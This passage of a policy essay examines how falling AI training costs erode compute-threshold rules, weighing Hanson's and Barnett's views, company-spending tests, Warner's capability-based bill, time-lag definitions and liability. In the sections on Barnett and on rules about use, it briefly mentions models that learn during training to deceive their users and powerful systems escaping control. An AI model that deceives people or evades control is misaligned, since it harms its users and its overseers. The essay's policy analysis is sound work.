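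Kumar and Manning's data allow a rough estimate of how fast coverage would grow. In their forecast, each tenfold range of size below the largest run contains about 15 notable models a year. With g = 3 and r = 5, a constant-capability threshold falls 15-fold a year relative to the largest run, or 1.2 tenfold ranges. The number of new models covered each year would therefore rise by about 18 annually, from 15 to nearly 70 after three years. This is steady growth with no natural end, as Hanson says, but the data don't show an explosion. The data omit many small models, so the true number would be higher and its growth might accelerate.

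Regulation of ordinary computers would come later. In the example from the first section, 16,000 chips took about 181 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. For one chip to reach the same capability in the same time, the compute needed would have to fall 16,000-fold. That would take almost nine years at g = 3 and just over four at g = 10. It could take much longer, because Gundlach and colleagues found that small runs gain much less from new methods than large runs do.

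Hanson grants that rules covering only the most powerful systems of the moment might make sense if stronger AIs could restrain weaker ones. But if the rules greatly limited those systems, more and more developers would catch up with them. The two formulas support this. When the frontier's capability stops rising, "the most powerful systems" means a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of g each year. A constant-rank rule then has to cover as many developers as a constant-capability rule.

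This objection doesn't apply to laws that let the frontier keep moving. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, mostly requires reports and audits, although it includes a power to suspend dangerous models. Hanson thinks even light regulation of the top systems would in effect need a world government, because many countries would soon have developers to regulate. Kumar and Manning's forecast of around 15 new models a year near the frontier gives little support for the idea that this would happen soon, though it doesn't cover where the developers will be.

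### Barnett's case for acting early

Barnett begins with the same trend in *The Closing Window*. He argues that if a capability takes less compute each year, governments that may one day want to restrain AI have to prepare while training still needs large, visible data centres. He wants them to be able to stop AI development later, but doesn't ask them to stop it now.

Barnett's proposed regime is much stricter than any existing law. States would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries verify all of this. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it causes catastrophic harm directly, helps build a model that does, or could be modified to do either.

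Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the threshold are safe. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. At first, governments have to lower the threshold for training in monitored data centres. Later, developers can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer chip was enough to train such a model, and he considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

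Waiting for a dangerous model to appear would make control harder. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it can take only a few. Once the model exists, governments would have to supervise far smaller clusters and could not verify that its developer had deleted every copy.

The controls could fail well before a single chip is enough for the run. In the same example, a developer with 1,000 chips could match the 16,000-chip run in about two and a half years at g = 3, or 14 months at g = 10. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding undeclared sites is the first enforcement task to become intractable as the compute needed falls.

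None of this shows when it will be too late to act. Barnett says that nobody knows how far hardware can spread before it has spread too far, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty means that they might act many years before they need to, or after the decisive capability has already become cheap. His argument is stronger for measures that are useful either way, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. He says these first steps would cost relatively little.

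Hanson and Barnett both expect that controls on a fixed level of capability will have to reach smaller and smaller developers. Hanson therefore asks whether the danger is bad enough to justify regulation that he expects to be unreliable and damaging. Barnett thinks it may be, and wants governments to prepare before control becomes even more burdensome. The falling cost of AI doesn't settle their disagreement, because it isn't evidence of how likely powerful systems are to escape control or how much harm they would do.

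Hanson and Barnett differ more sharply on what governments could learn by waiting. Hanson argues that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would also prevent much of that learning. Barnett's plan would let people keep running existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous, which leaves some room for research on control, but it would not provide examples of the stronger systems that worry him most.

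Of the proposals here, only Barnett's restrictions on research would reduce g itself. Cutting g from 3 to 1.5 would move the single-chip date in the example from about nine years away to about 24. But the restrictions would also extend regulation from a few large developers to individual researchers, the kind of expansion Hanson warns about. Barnett suggests regularly interviewing the relatively small group of people who can advance the frontier. He concedes that researchers could move to uncooperative countries, and that restrictions on people would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

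## Could a different trigger replace compute?

Lawmakers could also replace compute thresholds with triggers based on the developer's size or the model's capabilities, or they could regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves. Compute thresholds go out of date mainly because AI gets cheaper, so an alternative is an improvement only if falling costs weaken it less.

### Regulating companies

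Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, made an early case against the thresholds in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Because compute is a cost, he argued, every developer already wants to get the same result with less of it, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to try. By contrast, Dodd-Frank, an American banking law, treats banks differently according to how much capital they hold, and most companies want to grow anyway.

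Ball saw a familiar dilemma: a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, while a rising one misses the smaller firms that catch up. He doubted that rules for only the largest firms would add much safety, because those firms already tested their models extensively.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball also raised an enforcement problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. The bill would have made data centres check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could split a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four data centres, and each would handle only 5 × 10²⁵, too few to trigger the check. The developer's own duties would stay the same, because they depend on the total, but outsiders would find that total harder to check. Ball says nobody knows yet whether a run can be split among data centres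 owned by different companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose an alternative to compute thresholds. They argue that the law should place duties on large AI companies, whichever models those companies are training. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

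Part of the case against compute thresholds is that training compute is getting harder to define. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated operations should count twice. It is also unclear whether a smaller model should be covered if its developer trains it using a better design that a covered model discovered. American states could answer such questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

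They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method that a company failed to protect. Or a company might own a skilled autonomous agent that knows little biology and a much weaker model that has learned non-public data about biological threats. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A law that regulates the company can require it to manage such combinations. Such a law also doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found.

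A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

Their proposal covers roughly the firms that Ball saw little value in regulating a year earlier. But they give the rules a different purpose: to help governments and the public learn about risks that are still poorly understood.

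### Revenue and spending tests

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use company size only to decide which developers of models above 10²⁶ operations have extra duties. The table combines figures from the California Department of Technology and the U.S. House of Representatives with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause.

| Test | Revenue | AI spending | Period | Needs a model above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
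| SB 53, large developer | Over $500 million | No test | Previous calendar year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No test | Over $1 billion | Previous or current calendar year | No |

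The federal test for a large developer counts spending over 36 months, so its $1 billion threshold averages $333 million a year, about a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan's test requires. The matching revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year. A laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money and sells $100 million of services a year would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California. If it sold nothing, it would fall outside the higher tiers of both, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would still cover it. California also counts revenue from outside AI, so an oil company that trained one frontier model could be a large developer immediately.

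Growing budgets can push a company over a spending test, but cheaper chips don't, because a company with a fixed budget gets more computing for the same money. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that now spends $200 million a year would pass $1 billion in about 2.7 years. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that a company-based test would need changing much less often than a compute threshold, which is plausible.

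A spending test is worse than a compute test at catching a cheap copy of a dangerous model, because cheaper hardware makes the cost of a given capability fall faster (by a factor of g × h a year) than the number of operations it needs (by a factor of g). Suppose the first developer with a dangerous capability is at four times the threshold under either test, and the spending needed falls in line with the cost of training.

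| Yearly efficiency factor | Time until a compute test misses the capability | Time until a spending test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 15 months | 12 months |
| g = 10 | 7.2 months | 6.5 months |

The spending test probably fails even sooner than this, because followers can skip much of the leader's research. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3 cost about $5.6 million. A company that spent fifty times that in a year, to cover staff, experiments and failed runs, would spend about $280 million, far below $1 billion.

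Ball's original objection also applies to spending, because companies like to cut their research budgets. It doesn't apply to revenue, but revenue is an even weaker indicator of what a company's models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They write that strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They recommend huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that frontier companies would still need their own rules.

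### Testing for the danger itself

Newsom, quoted in Transformer, had asked whether the law should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and computation. In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill of that kind, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition mentions neither compute nor money.

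An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to decide which capabilities qualify, and reassess them periodically. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before releasing it. A provider that didn't would get a week's notice to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

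Falling costs don't weaken this definition, because it covers a model that can help someone attack a power grid whether training cost $1 billion or $1 million. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the bill as a testing requirement for the country's "most advanced AI models", but the definition doesn't depend on how a model ranks against others. A small model that only matches last year's best is covered if the Board still considers that level of capability dangerous. The number of covered models would therefore keep growing as training got cheaper, which Hanson expects of any rule that holds capability constant.

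The drawback is that somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. With a compute threshold, the developer can work this out before training begins. Under Warner's bill, the developer has to know three weeks before release what the finished model can do and what it could do after someone modified it. The tester therefore has to try fine-tuning the model and removing its safeguards, as well as testing it as it stands.

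Developers might not have the official tests at first. The Board could take up to 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting, and the section on access doesn't delay the providers' duty until the tests exist. The law firm King & Spalding advises developers to be ready to document why they consider a model covered or not. Its *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) also notes that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results, and that a company could release its model without government approval. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends.

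Because the duty depends on release, it doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also think a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. Warner's definition depends on what a model can do, so it applies even if the developer hasn't discovered the danger. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had avoided looking.

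California's own criteria would make it hard for the state to adopt a definition like Warner's. The California Department of Technology, which must advise on updating SB 53, has to aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply as early as possible. Capability tests do badly on all three criteria.

Tests also become less informative over time, because models become too capable for them and developers train models to do well on them. Cheaper inference lets a regulator check for the same danger at a lower cost each year. But testing the best available models has been getting more expensive, and those models are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

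In June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to voluntarily submit covered models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding. A company can submit a borderline model without first settling whether it counts as a covered model. But a start-up with a cheap and dangerous model can decline to submit it.

The European Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations without anyone having to test every small model, but someone has to notice a model that warrants designation, which may happen only after its release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition that changes over time. It cites the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as a precedent.

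### No more than a year behind

Regulators could make a comparison with the best models precise by measuring the gap in time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They propose outside audits of the companies that build them, and use the definition to describe the field, not as the text of a law.

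This definition adjusts to falling costs without anyone updating a number. Matching last year's best model takes 1/g of the compute that model used. If the best model each year comes from the largest run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year, then matching last year's best takes 1/(5g) of the compute in this year's largest run. That is a fifteenth at g = 3 and a fiftieth at g = 10. The definition therefore works like a frontier-connected threshold whose fraction shrinks when algorithms improve faster.

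The regulator has to know how far behind each model is instead of the size of the largest run, and that gap depends on the test. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on short cyber tasks and further behind in the simulated network attack, though how much further is unclear.

A cheap copy of a dangerous model is covered if it appears within a year of the original's performance becoming the best available. A later copy is too far behind the best models to count, although it may be just as dangerous as the original.

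### Compute first, then capability

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), call compute an excellent initial filter and suggest evaluating the capabilities of the models it selects. They made this recommendation in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, addressed to a working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. They preferred this approach to tests based on the developer's size, at least at the time. In reply to the objection about inference, they say that for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better.

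They also thought legislators spent too much effort arguing about the number itself. A law could exclude small businesses, for example, or require smaller developers to file reports but not to run the same tests. It could exempt a model that hasn't contributed to the risk in question after months of use, or that has fallen out of use. Exemptions like these would remove many older models that a fixed threshold keeps covering.

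An invented example shows the filter's benefits and drawbacks. Developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. Capability tests identify 90 per cent of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A compute threshold selects 50 models, 6 of them dangerous. In the last row, better algorithms have left only 2 dangerous models above the same threshold.

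| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 49.5 |
| Test those above the threshold | 50 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| The same, after algorithms improve | 50 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 2.4 |

The filter cuts the number of tests by 95 per cent and nearly eliminates false alarms, but the models it removes are never tested. If a law covers only models that are above the threshold and found to be dangerous, the second condition reduces over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. The law also needs a way to cover small models when there is evidence that they are dangerous, as the EU's does. Weil and colleagues also want regulators to update the threshold regularly, which would slow the decline in the last row if the updates included lowering the threshold.

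California didn't follow the advice on capability. SB 53 combines the compute threshold with a revenue test.

### Three models compared

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a large laboratory uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, which no earlier model could do. The laboratory has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years and earned $8 billion.

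Eighteen months later, a start-up matches it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. The compute needed has fallen about 4.6-fold a year, within the working range of 3- to 10-fold. The start-up has spent $200 million in total and has almost no revenue.

The third model only forecasts the weather. A research institute trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $278 million at the rental price used earlier.

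| Test | Laboratory's model | Start-up's model | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁶ operations, any AI system | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Over 10²⁶ operations, general-purpose models only | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Over $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Dangerous capability | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| No more than a year behind the best | Covered | Missed if the frontier has moved on | Not covered |
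| Compute filter, then capability evaluation | Covered | Missed | Not covered |

The top row matches a Senate bill, S. 2938, that would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying. The FRONTIER Act excludes the weather model without any capability test, because the U.S. House of Representatives text requires a frontier model to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. So a compute threshold can spare specialised scientific models if the legislature words the definition carefully, although the same wording would also exempt a dangerous specialised biology model.

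Every test covers the laboratory, but only the capability test is certain to cover the start-up. Even then, unless someone examines the start-up's model before release, the regulator may learn what it can do at the same time as everyone else. The start-up's run is five times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a compute threshold that low would have caught it without anyone examining the model. But if the compute needed falls 4.6-fold a year, the same capability would take less than 10²⁵ operations about a year later.

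### Rules on use and liability

Some people would regulate how AI models are used rather than the models themselves. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution considers such rules broadly feasible and already under way, while he thinks rules on frontier development face harder problems, such as verifying that developers comply (Koonin, 2026). Falling costs don't make rules on use obsolete, because fraud is illegal however little the model cost, but they do increase the number of people able to break those rules.

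Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the most worrying risks can't be controlled by regulating how models are used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also be a heavier burden than rules on a few developers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have applied to a small business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

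Legal liability, which makes developers pay for harm they cause, needs no compute threshold either. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, who wrote the liability part of the LawAI comments, argue that it suits uncertain risks and is compatible with innovation. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, property damage above $1 billion is catastrophic, and a start-up with $20 million could pay only 2 per cent of that. As training gets cheaper, more of the developers able to cause such damage will be too small to pay for it. Insurance could cover some of the rest, and Weil and colleagues see it as a complement to liability. If lawmakers made insurance compulsory, however, they would again need a test to decide which developers must buy it.
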